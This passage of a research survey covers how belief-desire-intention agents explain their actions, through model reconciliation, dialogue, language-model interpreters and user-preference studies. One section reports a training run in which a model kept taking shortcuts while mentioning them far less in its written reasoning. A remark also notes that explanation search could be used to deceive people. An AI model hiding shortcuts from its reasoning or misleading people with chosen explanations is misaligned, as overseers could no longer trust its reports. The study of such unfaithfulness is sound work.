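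second robot:  1.0 (sets off) × 0.4 (gets through) × 0.9 (presses) = 0.36
```

The second robot is more determined to get coffee than the first, but they have the same intention value. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would find that neither intends to get coffee when it leaves the desk. This explains the second robot poorly, because it sets off for the kitchen every time.

Montese is working on a repair called potential intention. This is the highest value the intention could reach if the agent always chose the best actions for fulfilling the desire, while the world stayed as it is. For the first robot it is 1 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. For the second it is 1 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. Comparing these with the actual value of 0.36 separates the two cases:

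| Robot | Intention | Potential intention | Intention ÷ potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The division illustrates that the second robot did nearly everything it could to get coffee, while the first did less than half, though the division is not part of Montese's definition. Montese also plans to use the comparison to find actions that serve a desire badly.

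A large gap can have more than one cause. The robot may prefer another outcome, or it may have failed to learn that pressing the button produces coffee. The accuracy of the potential also depends on the observations. If there is a second corridor that neither robot has ever used, the graph omits that route and underestimates what they could have achieved. A BDI agent's plan library and record of preferences help to distinguish these cases, which is a strong argument for building explicit reasons into an agent when the designer has the choice.

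### Language models as interpreters

Language models let BDI agents hold ordinary conversations, which they could not do before. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) connects the two so that the BDI agent makes the decisions and the language model handles the conversation. The system works with existing Jason programs. An interpreter agent sends the other agents extra plans that let them report their beliefs and the events they can respond to. When a person types a message, the system finds the closest match among these beliefs and events, and a language model turns the result into a formal message. The receiving agent handles this message as if another agent had sent it, and the language model translates the agent's reply into plain English.

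*Let Me Talk to You!*, by the same authors, describes more fully how the system produces explanations. The user picks an event, the interpreter requests a plan from the agent that responds to it, and the language model describes that plan. This can answer "how do you get coffee?" but not "why did you go to the kitchen this morning?", because the plan doesn't record what happened that morning. It may not even be the plan the agent used. Jo's agent has three plans for getting coffee, and the request returns one whose trigger matches, so the user could be told about the shop after the agent had gone to the kitchen. To answer the second question, the language model would need the agent's record of that decision.

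Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's translation isn't guaranteed to preserve what the agent meant. Even a small change of wording can distort an explanation. If "I used the kitchen plan" becomes "I chose the kitchen", the user may think that the agent weighed its options. The system does have a safeguard when translating messages from the user, since it tells them when it can't match a message to anything the agent knows.

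A language model can also take over part of the decision. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of English and a language model determines whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's condition. The plans remain readable, so a user could see that the agent used the office plan because the condition "someone can let me in" held. But if the agent believed only that the light was on in Ann's office, the model would have inferred the condition from that belief, and the agent would have no rule to cite for the inference.

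### What generated plans leave out

Some systems let the language model write the plans themselves. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, extend AgentSpeak so that an agent can ask a model for new plans while it runs. The benefit is obvious. If a coffee van parks outside the building, this kind of agent could get a plan for using it on the spot:

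```
+!getCoffee : vanOutside <- goto(van); pay(van); getCoffee(van).
```

Winikoff and colleagues warn that such plans may weaken traceability, because they lack a stable symbolic structure. How much the agent loses depends on the question:

| Question | Stored plan | Generated plan |
|---|---|---|
| What was this step for? | The agent cites the goal and the plan | The same, if the agent saved the plan |
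| Why could you use this plan? | It cites a condition that a programmer wrote | It cites a condition that the model wrote |
| Why not another plan? | It compares the plans for the same goal | It can compare only the plans it has saved |
| Why do you have this plan at all? | The programmer can answer | Nobody may know |

Once the agent has saved the van plan, the methods for explaining stored plans apply, and the agent can explain that it walked to the van to buy coffee. It can't explain why the model proposed a van rather than, say, a vending machine. The agent may also produce a different plan tomorrow, with new goal names that nobody has checked to see if listeners understand them. If the model writes a condition that has little to do with the plan, the agent will still cite it as a reason. Developers could reduce these problems by making the model choose from a fixed list of goals and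 beliefs, and by saving every plan it proposes, including the rejected ones.

### Does a model's written reasoning contain its real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Montese doubts that this text is equivalent to the missing record, though it often reads like a list of beliefs and goals. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and Montese thinks this weakens the causal link that a purpose-based explanation needs. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for such agents.

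*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but it was still taking them, and the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

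The result comes from one training run and concerns one kind of omission, so it doesn't give a general rate of unfaithfulness in written reasoning. It does show that when a model writes less about its shortcuts, the drop can partly reflect a change in what it writes rather than in what it does. The reasoning was also incomplete to begin with, as the figure of 11.2% shows. An ordinary BDI log isn't exposed to this pressure, because the code that writes "plan selected: kitchen" doesn't learn from anyone's reaction to it.

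One response is to check the reasoning against a trace, a record of what the agent did. Participants in Vineis and colleagues' study found explanations backed by a trace more faithful, but people can't see inside the model, so their judgement is weak evidence. A trace is useful for finding actions the model failed to mention, but it can't show whether a stated reason had any influence.

Johnson's Debrief suggests a more direct test of changing the fact that the model cites and running the decision again. If a model writes that it chose the coffee van because Ann was out, but still chooses the van just as often when Ann is in, her absence probably wasn't the reason. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a developer would have to run both versions many times, whereas a decision that follows the TriQPAN rules needs only one rerun.

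## What the agent must know about the person it explains to

Even a reason that did influence the decision may not help the person who hears it. Suppose Jo's agent goes to the kitchen and explains that Ann was out. A colleague who thought Ann was at her desk now understands the choice. The explanation doesn't help another colleague, who saw Ann leave and is wondering why the agent didn't go to the shop. A visitor who doesn't know about Ann's pod machine can't see what she has to do with coffee.

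A foil like Winikoff's would help because it shows what the person expected, but it doesn't show which belief led them to expect it. Someone who asks "why not Ann's office?" may think Ann is in, or may know she is out and think she leaves her door open. A person's traits may help predict what kind of explanation they prefer, but those traits don't show what the person knows about Ann.

### Correcting the explainee's model

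Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe explanations that use only the agent's own view of the task as a soliloquy. Their alternative, model reconciliation, uses two models. The agent's model contains the starting facts, the goals, and the pre-conditions, effects and cost of every action. The explainee's model covers the same things but may contain mistakes. If the agent's plan is the best one in its own model but not in the explainee's, the explainee will find it puzzling. The agent then looks for the smallest set of corrections, *E*, that makes its plan the best one in the explainee's model too:

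```
cost(π, M) = the cost of plan π in model M (infinite if π fails there)
best(M)    = the cost of the cheapest plan in M

best for the agent:         cost(π, M_agent)         = best(M_agent)
puzzling to the explainee:  cost(π, M_explainee)     > best(M_explainee)
after the corrections:      cost(π, M_explainee + E) = best(M_explainee + E)
```

Each correction adds or removes one statement and must agree with the agent's own model. A BDI agent doesn't usually look for the optimal plan, but it can similarly check which plan it would select if it held the explainee's beliefs.

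Suppose that the shop plan also requires the shop to be open. A staff card is available, and the agent and a visitor both know Jo's ranking, which puts the shop first, Ann's office second and the kitchen last. They disagree about three facts:

| Fact | Agent's model | Visitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is in her office | No | Yes |
| The agent has money | Yes | No |
| The shop is open | No | Yes |

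The agent goes to the kitchen because it has no other option. The visitor expected it to go to Ann's office. With three disagreements, there are eight sets of corrections to consider, including the empty one:

| What the agent tells the visitor | Best plan in the visitor's model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ann's office |
| Ann is out | **Kitchen** |
| I have money | Shop |
| The shop is shut | Ann's office |
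| Ann is out, and I have money | Shop |
| Ann is out, and the shop is shut | **Kitchen** |
| I have money, and the shop is shut | Ann's office |
| All three | **Kitchen** |

To correct the visitor's expectation, the agent only needs to say that Ann is out. If it mentioned only the money, the visitor would form another wrong expectation.

The agent needs to know what the visitor thinks the agent's model contains. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines the explanation process in terms of a person's estimate of the robot's model. For example, a colleague may know that Ann is out but assume that the agent hasn't heard. Telling this colleague "Ann is out" wouldn't help, but "I knew that Ann was out" would.

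The agent could instead do what the person expects, so that it has nothing to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this may force the agent into a worse plan, and that the expected plan isn't always feasible. Here, the visitor expects the agent to go to a machine it can't use.

### Corrections that stop working

The shortest explanation can fail when the person learns more. Suppose the visitor accepts that Ann is out and then learns that the agent has money. The visitor still thinks the shop is open, so the agent's choice of the kitchen looks like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here is that Ann is out and the shop is shut.

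One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A person who doesn't know this will think that tucking in the arm is a wasted step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough until they learn that it also requires crouching. They will then expect a separate crouching step, because they don't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the robot's body. An explanation that stays sufficient after they learn about crouching is that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

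Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems. In two of the three domains, the models differed in ten ways, and one to three corrections were enough to make the plan look best. In the third, a logistics domain with five differences, the shortest explanation had to correct four or all five. The search also slows down sharply as the number of differences grows. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

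There may also be more than one smallest set of corrections. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, so the agent can't choose the best explanation just by counting corrections.

A BDI agent's correction can also be true and effective without being faithful to how the agent decided. Suppose Jo's agent takes the first usable plan in its file, which is the kitchen plan. Telling the visitor "Ann is out" would still make the kitchen look right, but the agent never checked whether she was in. The explainer should therefore choose only from beliefs that the trace shows the agent used in its decision. Chakraborti and colleagues raise the more serious risk that a planner free to choose corrections it knows to be false could use the same search to deceive people.

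### When nobody knows what the person believes

The main objection to model reconciliation is that the agent rarely has the explainee's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this but assume for their purposes that the agent has the model, in the same planning language as its own. For their experiments, they made the "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. The results therefore show how well the search works once the agent has the explainee's model, but not how the agent could get it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title as theirs, adds that even an agent with this model would find it hard to allow for a person's cognitive abilities and preferences.

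One response is to prepare for several possible listeners. Sarwar describes work from 2018 on conformant explanations, which hold across a set of possible models. Suppose the agent can't tell whether it is talking to the visitor or to a colleague who knows that Ann is out and that the agent has money, but thinks the shop is open. The visitor needs to hear about Ann, and the colleague needs to hear about the shop. An explanation that includes both facts works for either person, though each would hear one fact they didn't need. But the explanation gets longer as the agent considers more possibilities, and it may still fail if the person's real model isn't among them.

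The agent can also learn from people's reactions. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a system by Sreedharan and colleagues that generates explanations in advance and uses machine learning to predict which ones will clear up which puzzling step. When a user marks a step as inexplicable, the system presents the explanations most likely to help. This avoids writing out the person's model, but it requires data from people who found similar steps puzzling.

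In *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022), a BDI agent assumes that the observer's model has the same structure as its own but different probabilities. The agent then reports whatever most raises the probability that the observer assigns to its actual intention. Suppose the agent is going to the kitchen, but the observer thinks the kitchen, Ann's office and the shop are equally likely destinations. The kitchen and Ann's office are along the same corridor, so "I'm going down the corridor" raises the probability of the kitchen from a third to a half. "I'm fetching my staff card" rules out the other two destinations and raises it to one, so the agent should report that.

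In a user study, people guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it reported its steps this way than when it listed them forwards or backwards. This is useful evidence about how to convey an agent's intentions, but that is only part of explaining why it acts. The assumption of a shared structure would also fail for a visitor who doesn't know that the kitchen machine needs a card, because that visitor couldn't use the card as a clue.

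In some settings a system can't model the person it explains to because it doesn't yet know who that will be. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) considers reports for the next worker on a task, who may not have been chosen when the system writes the report. The system therefore does not model the reader and focuses on establishing the state of the task and where each piece of information came from. Similarly, a BDI agent may not know who will read its log weeks later.

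Krarup and colleagues also accept that the user and the planner may have different models, but they let the user add constraints instead of trying to correct the user's model. The user can then discover what is wrong with an alternative without first telling the planner what they believe.

### Guessing the mistake from the question

A question often contains enough information to find the mistake behind it. Someone who asks a robot why it can't pick up the green mug presumably believes that there is a green mug and that the robot could pick it up. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this in a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. A language model extracts the action and the object from the question, and then compares them with the robot's data in four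 steps:

| Check | Result that ends the search | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object in the robot's database? | No | The robot doesn't know this kind of object. |
| Is the action available now? | Yes | The robot can do it after all. |
| Is the object in the robot's model of the scene? | No | The robot hasn't located it. |
| Is an unmet condition blocking the action? | Yes | The robot names the condition. |
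| | No | The robot has never learned to do this. |

A BDI agent could run similar checks on its plan library and beliefs. If someone asked why it couldn't get coffee from Ann's office, it would check whether it had a plan for that and, if so, which part of the plan's context condition was false.

The robot's beliefs can be wrong too, which classical model reconciliation doesn't allow for. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's model. When the robot hasn't located an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. The user can correct only what the robot believes about the current scene, since teaching it a new object or skill often requires an expert.

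Besch and colleagues tested the explanations and recovery suggestions on 40 situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained every case of a missing object and 79% of the cases with an unmet condition. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's data. For example, the kitchen cabinet was named `ikea_bagganas`, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. When the researchers supplied a dictionary of such terms, accuracy on unmet conditions rose to 92%. A vision-language model given a view of the scene but not the robot's data did considerably worse, which suggests that the explanations depended on the robot's own records and not just on common sense.

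These are encouraging results for a small language model, but the test was narrow. It included 11 situations with an unmet condition, and the graders were one of the researchers and the same language model that had produced the answers. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. The method also depends on questions of the form "Why can't you do this?", which reveal much more about what the person believes than a question like "Why did you go to the kitchen?"

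### Comparing two versions of a run

Dennis and Oren let the person reveal their beliefs gradually, in a dialogue. Each participant has a version of the run, covering what the agent perceived, believed, selected and did at each moment. One participant would normally be the agent, so its version would be correct. The participants reveal parts of their versions to each other until they find a difference or establish that they agree.

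The dialogue starts with a question about an action and works backwards through plans and beliefs to what the agent perceived:

| Move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Ask why the agent did something | Deny that it happened, or name the plan that caused it |
| Ask why the agent didn't do something | Reply that it did, or ask why it should have |
| Name a plan | Accept it, ask why the agent selected it, name a rival plan, or reply that the plan is unknown |
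| Name a rival plan | As above, or reply that the original plan takes precedence |
| Ask why the agent selected a plan | List the beliefs that made the plan usable, and when they held |
| State a belief | Accept it, ask why it held, or deny that it held throughout that time |
| Ask why a belief did or didn't hold | Cite something the agent perceived, or an earlier plan that changed the belief |

Dennis and Oren define these moves for SimpleBDI, a small language in which each plan has conditions, changes to beliefs and at most one action. Time advances by one at each stage of the reasoning cycle, in which the agent perceives, selects a plan and then executes it.

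Suppose a colleague expected Jo's agent to set off for Ann's office at time 12 and asks why it didn't. The agent asks why it should have, and the colleague names the office plan. The agent knows this plan but didn't select it, so it asks what made the plan usable. The dialogue then compares the two versions of each condition:

| Point | Colleague's version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted coffee | From time 4 to 11 | The same |
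| Ann was in her office | From time 1 to 11 | Not from time 7 to 11 |

The colleague asks why the belief about Ann stopped holding. The agent replies that it perceived her leaving at time 6, and the dialogue ends because the agent has no earlier reason to give. The colleague has learned the one fact they were missing, and the agent didn't need to know in advance what the colleague believed.

Dennis and Oren prove several properties of these dialogues. A participant always has a legal reply to an open move. Every dialogue ends, because each line of questioning either closes or moves to an earlier time, and time starts at zero. The maximum number of moves grows only polynomially with the size of the program and the length of the run. If the two versions are identical, the dialogue won't produce a false disagreement. If they differ about an action, some dialogue will lead to the difference in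 plans, priorities or perceptions that caused it.

That last guarantee doesn't cover every dialogue the rules allow. In the coffee example, the agent could have answered the colleague's office plan by naming the kitchen plan it selected. The colleague could then have replied that the office plan takes precedence, which ends the dialogue. The agent also ranks the office plan above the kitchen plan, so they would have finished without mentioning Ann. Dennis and Oren's strategy of asking "why?" about a disputed point whenever possible prevents this, because the agent has to ask about the office plan first.

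Dennis and Oren's dialogues also guarantee only that at least one participant will be able to identify the disagreement, and that may not be the person who asked. In one example, a robot at a nuclear waste store inspects the barrels, and a user asks why it didn't inspect the wall. The user thinks the wall has priority, but the robot's program gives the two tasks equal priority. The dialogue ends when the user states this mistaken belief. The robot can now identify the disagreement, but the user can't until the robot tells them. Dennis and Oren describe this last step as easy but leave it outside the dialogue.

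The method requires the user to know which plan they expected, which beliefs it depends on and when those beliefs held, and to apply the agent's rules correctly. At worst, a dialogue finds only one disagreement, so someone with several mistaken beliefs may have to correct one and start again. Many of the dialogues the program generated contained digressions that would seem redundant to people, and Dennis and Oren selected the compact ones for publication. In their implementation, a second program takes the human's part. The proofs show that the method can find a disagreement, but a user study is needed to show whether people have the patience for it.

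### One log for developers, designers and users

A designer may know what kind of person will read an explanation without knowing what that person believes. In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) propose producing three accounts from one log. Developers get the implementation level, which follows the events in the agent language closely enough for debugging. Designers get the knowledge level, which describes the agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Users and experts in the application get the domain level, which relates the agent's behaviour to what the system is supposed to do for them.

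A program turns patterns of low-level events into higher-level ones. For example, it combines removing one belief and adding another into "I update the belief". Here is how it would treat the moment when Jo's agent adopts the kitchen plan, with an invented answer for the domain level:

| Level | Account |
|---|---|
| Implementation | The options for `getCoffee` are the kitchen plan and the shop plan. The agent selects the kitchen plan and creates intention 1, which is running. |
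| Design | I committed to my desire to get coffee, and it became an intention. |
| Domain | I'm using the kitchen because you asked me not to spend money. |

The design-level account is easier to read, but the translation removes the list of options. A designer who wants to know why the agent didn't go to the shop would need the developer's version. This is a flaw in the particular mapping, which could be changed to keep the rejected options. More generally, simpler wording doesn't help if the program leaves out the fact the reader needs.

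Yan and colleagues built the two lower levels for Jason, with a web page where readers can switch between them and follow a single desire from start to finish. They planned the domain level but didn't build it, because it needs a formal description of the system's requirements, which the log doesn't contain. Mauri and Minor (2025) report in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users* that the domain level was still missing from the later journal version, *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (2025).

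### "Why is my trike late?"

Mauri and Minor start from passengers' questions about a simulated fleet of self-driving electric tricycles. A small survey of potential users produced questions such as "Why is my trike late?" The agent has no goal or plan about being late, so nothing in the log is labelled as lateness.

Their solution is to list possible answers to each question in advance, with a test for each. A trike may be late because it had to charge its battery or because an earlier customer's trip overran. To test the second answer, the program finds the log entry in which the trike accepted the passenger's trip, then the entry for the trip it had accepted just before. It looks up the earlier trip's latest expected finishing time. If that trip was due to finish at 3:20 and the passenger's was due to start at 3:10, the program accepts the answer. A language model then puts the answer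 into everyday words, with as much detail as the user wants.

The program can also answer questions that use concepts the agent lacks. "Why is this trike responsible for me?" has three possible answers: the control centre assigned the trip and the trike was well suited to it, the trike was poorly suited but kept the trip after negotiating with others, or another trike passed the trip on. For simpler questions, such as when the trike will arrive, the program only has to look up a belief.

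This is probably the easiest of these methods for a passenger to use, because they choose a question from a list. However, it can only give causes that the designer thought of, and the current list of causes doesn't include traffic jams. The test for an overrunning trip also works only if a trike serves customers in the order it accepts them. If it accepted a booking for five o'clock and then one for three o'clock, the program could attribute the three o'clock delay to the five o'clock trip, which hadn't started. Mauri and Minor have demonstrated the approach with data structures and pseudocode, and they plan to find out what users ask before they build and evaluate the full system.

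### When the agent is wrong about the person

These methods need different information before they start, and they fail in different ways when that information is wrong:

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What happens if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of corrections | The person's model of the agent | The agent corrects a mistake the person didn't make, and the real one remains |
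| Corrections for several models | A list of models that includes the person's | The answer may fail in the same way, and is longer |
| Guessing from the question | Names and records that a language model can interpret | The robot explains the wrong problem, but the user can object |
| Dialogue | A shared vocabulary of plans, beliefs and times | The person can't make or follow the moves |
| Levels | The reader's role | The wording is too technical or too vague, but the reader can switch level |
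| Prepared questions | The questions people ask and the likely causes | The program finds no answer, or accepts a wrong one |

Model reconciliation is the most vulnerable to a wrong guess about what the person believes, because the method gives the agent no way to detect that its explanation didn't help. Dialogue is the most robust, since the person's replies reveal what they believe, but it is also the most work for them. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to guess the most likely correction first and start a dialogue only if the person is still puzzled. For example, if the agent says that Ann is out and the person replies that they saw her leave, the agent learns that they already knew this and should next tell them that the shop is shut.

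## Which explanations people prefer, and when they want one

An agent that has to guess which explanation a person wants should start with the kind people usually prefer. Harbers and colleagues bring together three studies of these preferences. In all three, a BDI program controlled characters in a training scenario, and people judged explanations that each cited a single factor, usually the action's parent goal, the goal above that, the belief that enabled the action, or the next goal.

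### Instructors, novices and cooks

Eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a simulated fire aboard a ship for about 20 minutes. They then explained 12 of the characters' actions in the way they thought would help trainees most. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one belief or goal and 26 contained two.

The instructors then picked the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action. In the second study, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting made the same kind of choice for 16 actions of a leading firefighter at a house fire. The rows below group the actions by how they relate to their parent goal. "Conditional" means the character does the action only if it holds certain beliefs.

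| Type of action | Group | Parent goal | Higher goal | Enabling belief | Fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in any order | Instructors | 33% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Steps in any order | Novices | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| Steps in a fixed order | Instructors | 51% | 21% | 28% | 0% |
| Steps in a fixed order | Novices | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| One of several options | Novices | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
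| Conditional | Novices | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

The instructors' fourth option was a belief from higher in the tree, and the novices' was the next goal. Averaged over all actions, the instructors chose a goal about 75% of the time, while the novices chose the enabling belief about 64% of the time.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices learn more from beliefs, because a belief often contains details of the situation that an outsider couldn't guess. A firefighter's goals are easier to infer, and experts may not realise this when they choose explanations for trainees. Experts may also think more about the bigger picture.

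But much of the gap arises because the two groups judged different actions. The instructors saw no conditional actions and no choices between options, the two types for which novices overwhelmingly wanted a belief as the explanation. For the types that both groups judged, the novices chose a belief 43% of the time and the instructors 25%. The two groups hardly differ on steps in a fixed order. Most of the remaining gap comes from steps that can be done in any order, where the comparison is between three actions on a ship and five at a house.

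The third study, by Broekens and colleagues, used a simulated cook and 30 people who knew how to make pancakes. Each person rated only one kind of explanation, so there were ten people per column here. The scale ran from 1 to 5:

| Type of action | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One of several options | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Steps in a fixed order | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

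The parent goal scored higher than the enabling belief in every row, which fits the idea that people who know a task tend to prefer goals. However, no participant compared the two, so one group of ten may have rated more generously than another. The scores are also mediocre. Harbers and colleagues call them above average because they exceed 2.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3.

When the same people could mark any parts of the goal tree they would use in an explanation, they marked 1.7 on average, often a belief together with a goal. (Without one person who marked a great many, the average was 1.5.)

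We can't tell from these data whether familiarity with a task changes what explanations people want. The three groups differed in familiarity, but also in the task, the actions, the options offered and the question they answered. The instructors judged what would help someone else, rather than what helped them, as the novices did. A proper test would give experts and novices the same actions and explanations.

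### Children and their parents

*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) reports a 2017 experiment that did hold the material constant, but compared age groups instead of levels of expertise. The participants were 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents at a camp for children with type 1 diabetes. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to support a fictional boy called Jimmy, and offered two explanations for each. For example, the robot had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. One explanation gave a belief (Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar) and the other gave a goal (the robot wanted to teach him to cope with such episodes).

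Both groups preferred goals. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

Kaptein offers two possible reasons for the difference between adults and children. Adults may care more about the purpose of instruction, or children may be keener to see things from the robot's point of view, which an explanation based on beliefs requires. The general preference for explanations based on goals would also fit the familiarity hypothesis, because everyone at the camp lived with diabetes. Testing that hypothesis would require a group of families who didn't live with diabetes.

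Participants had to choose one explanation, so the experiment couldn't show whether they wanted both. It also left out emotions, which Kaptein studied separately by showing people films of a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation. People mentioned emotions when explaining either one, though slightly less often for the robot. If people want such reasons from a standard BDI agent, the designer would have to add a model of emotion, because the agent doesn't have one.

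### Is one reason enough?

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested longer explanations, and included valuings. In their scenario, a phone assistant called SAM buys its owner a bus ticket home. The owner usually walks or cycles, so this comes as a surprise, and they press a button for an explanation. SAM's full answer has five parts:

- *Beliefs:* no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus.
- *Valuing:* the bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the owner.
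- *Link:* the owner needs a ticket to take the bus.
- *Desire:* SAM wants the owner to be able to catch the bus.

Seventy-four people, many of them students, ranked this answer and four shorter ones. The middle columns of this table are an interpretation based on SAM's full answer, and show which of the owner's usual options each version rules out:

| Contents | Explains why not cycle? | Explains why not walk? | Preference |
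|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| All four kinds of factor | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Valuing only | No | Yes | Middle |
| Beliefs and desire | Yes | No | Lowest |
| Beliefs only | Yes | No | Lowest |

Winikoff and Sidorenko also estimated that including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including a desire by 1.7, a difference that wasn't significant. Including the link cut the odds by 69%, but only the longest answer had a link, so people may have disliked that answer's length.

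People may have preferred explanations with a valuing largely because of the scenario. Walking is always possible, so no belief about bicycles or money can explain why SAM didn't leave the owner to walk. Winikoff's rules call for a valuing in this case. If the owner had only ever cycled, "there was no bicycle" might have been enough. One scenario can show that people miss a valuing when the explanation needs it, but it can't show that they want one every time.

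The participants also rated each answer by itself. They found the valuing alone more believable than the full answer, meaning that they could imagine a person saying it. But they found the full answer more acceptable as a valid explanation of what SAM did. The answer with beliefs and a valuing rated well for both believability and acceptability.

From these results, Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that single-factor explanations are too short. The navy instructors gave only one reason in 70% of their explanations, which seems to conflict with this conclusion. But the instructors were writing explanations and SAM's participants were reading them, and people may well offer fewer reasons than they would like to receive. The ready-made explanations in the earlier studies also had only one factor each, so choosing one doesn't show that it was enough. The pancake cooks often combined factors when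 they were free to do so.

The number of factors is also a poor measure of an explanation's length. In the sample wording, SAM's valuing takes 27 words, while the two beliefs and the desire together take 17. The valuing alone ranked as well as the full answer, so one factor can do as well as several if it contains the comparison people are looking for. Both sets of results are compatible with using about two or three factors, chosen to cover the options the person had in mind. Neither set includes explanations with close to the 18 factors that Winikoff's rules could produce in a larger tree.

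### Do personal traits matter?

A much larger study tested the combination of a goal and a belief directly. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 468 people in the UK about a household robot. Each person read about 28 actions, such as preparing a meal, and rated one explanation of each from 1 to 7 for usefulness. Seven of the explanations cited a belief (it was close to a usual mealtime), seven cited a goal, seven cited both, and seven just restated the action. The total for each kind could therefore range from 7 to 49:

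| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| Restated action | 20 |

The combination of beliefs and goals came first, or tied for first, for 64% of people. Beliefs alone and goals alone didn't differ significantly. Giving any one reason raised the median by at least 16 points, and a second reason added another four to six.

Kopecka and colleagues then looked for traits that predict what a person will find useful. People who saw the robot as more rational rated all three kinds of reason higher. People who saw it as more autonomous rated explanations that included a belief higher. People with a more positive attitude to the robot rated everything higher, including the restated actions, so this attitude is little help in choosing which explanation to give. Whether people enjoyed difficult thinking made no detectable difference.

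To remove the effect of this general friendliness, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the restated actions from their other ratings. Two new patterns then appeared: real reasons had less of an advantage over restatements among people who were anxious about the robot, and explanations with a belief had less of an advantage among people who attend to the whole scene more than to details. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that anxious people may dislike explanations that tell them more about the robot's reasoning.

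Their own figures suggest something else. These are the changes in rating for each extra point of anxiety:

```
belief explanations:   -0.343
restated actions:      +1.021
difference:            -0.343 - 1.021 = -1.364
```

Three-quarters of the effect of anxiety comes from the restated actions, which anxious people seem to have rated higher. For attention, the share is even larger. Neither trait had a significant effect on the original ratings of the real reasons, so neither is a good basis for withholding those reasons.

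One trait did predict a preference for the combined explanation both before and after the subtraction. People who tend to see events as caused jointly by a person and their circumstances rated it higher, by about 0.6 points out of 49 per step on the trait scale before the subtraction and 1.5 after it. This makes sense because a goal describes the robot and a belief often describes its circumstances. But the effect is small, and an agent would have to give its user a questionnaire to use it. Giving everyone an explanation that combines a belief with a goal would be simpler and probably nearly as good.

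### Surprise as a sign that someone wants an explanation

A robot that explained every action would soon become annoying, so it also needs a way to decide when to explain. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* describes a survey of 33 people from universities, who read up to six scenarios about a robot that helps in the kitchen. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

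Across 120 such answers, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The fitted equation gives these probabilities:

```
odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise
```

| Surprise | Probability of wanting an explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 42% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 (extremely) | 99% |

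Surprise is a good sign that someone wants an explanation, but a robot that waited for strong surprise would stay silent in many cases where people wanted one. The exact percentages are uncertain because the analysis seems to treat the 120 answers as independent, although each person gave several. Every scenario included an action that the researchers expected to be surprising, so we can't tell from the survey how often people want explanations of routine behaviour.

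The participants then rated six possible explanations for each surprising action, again from 1 to 5:

| Content | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

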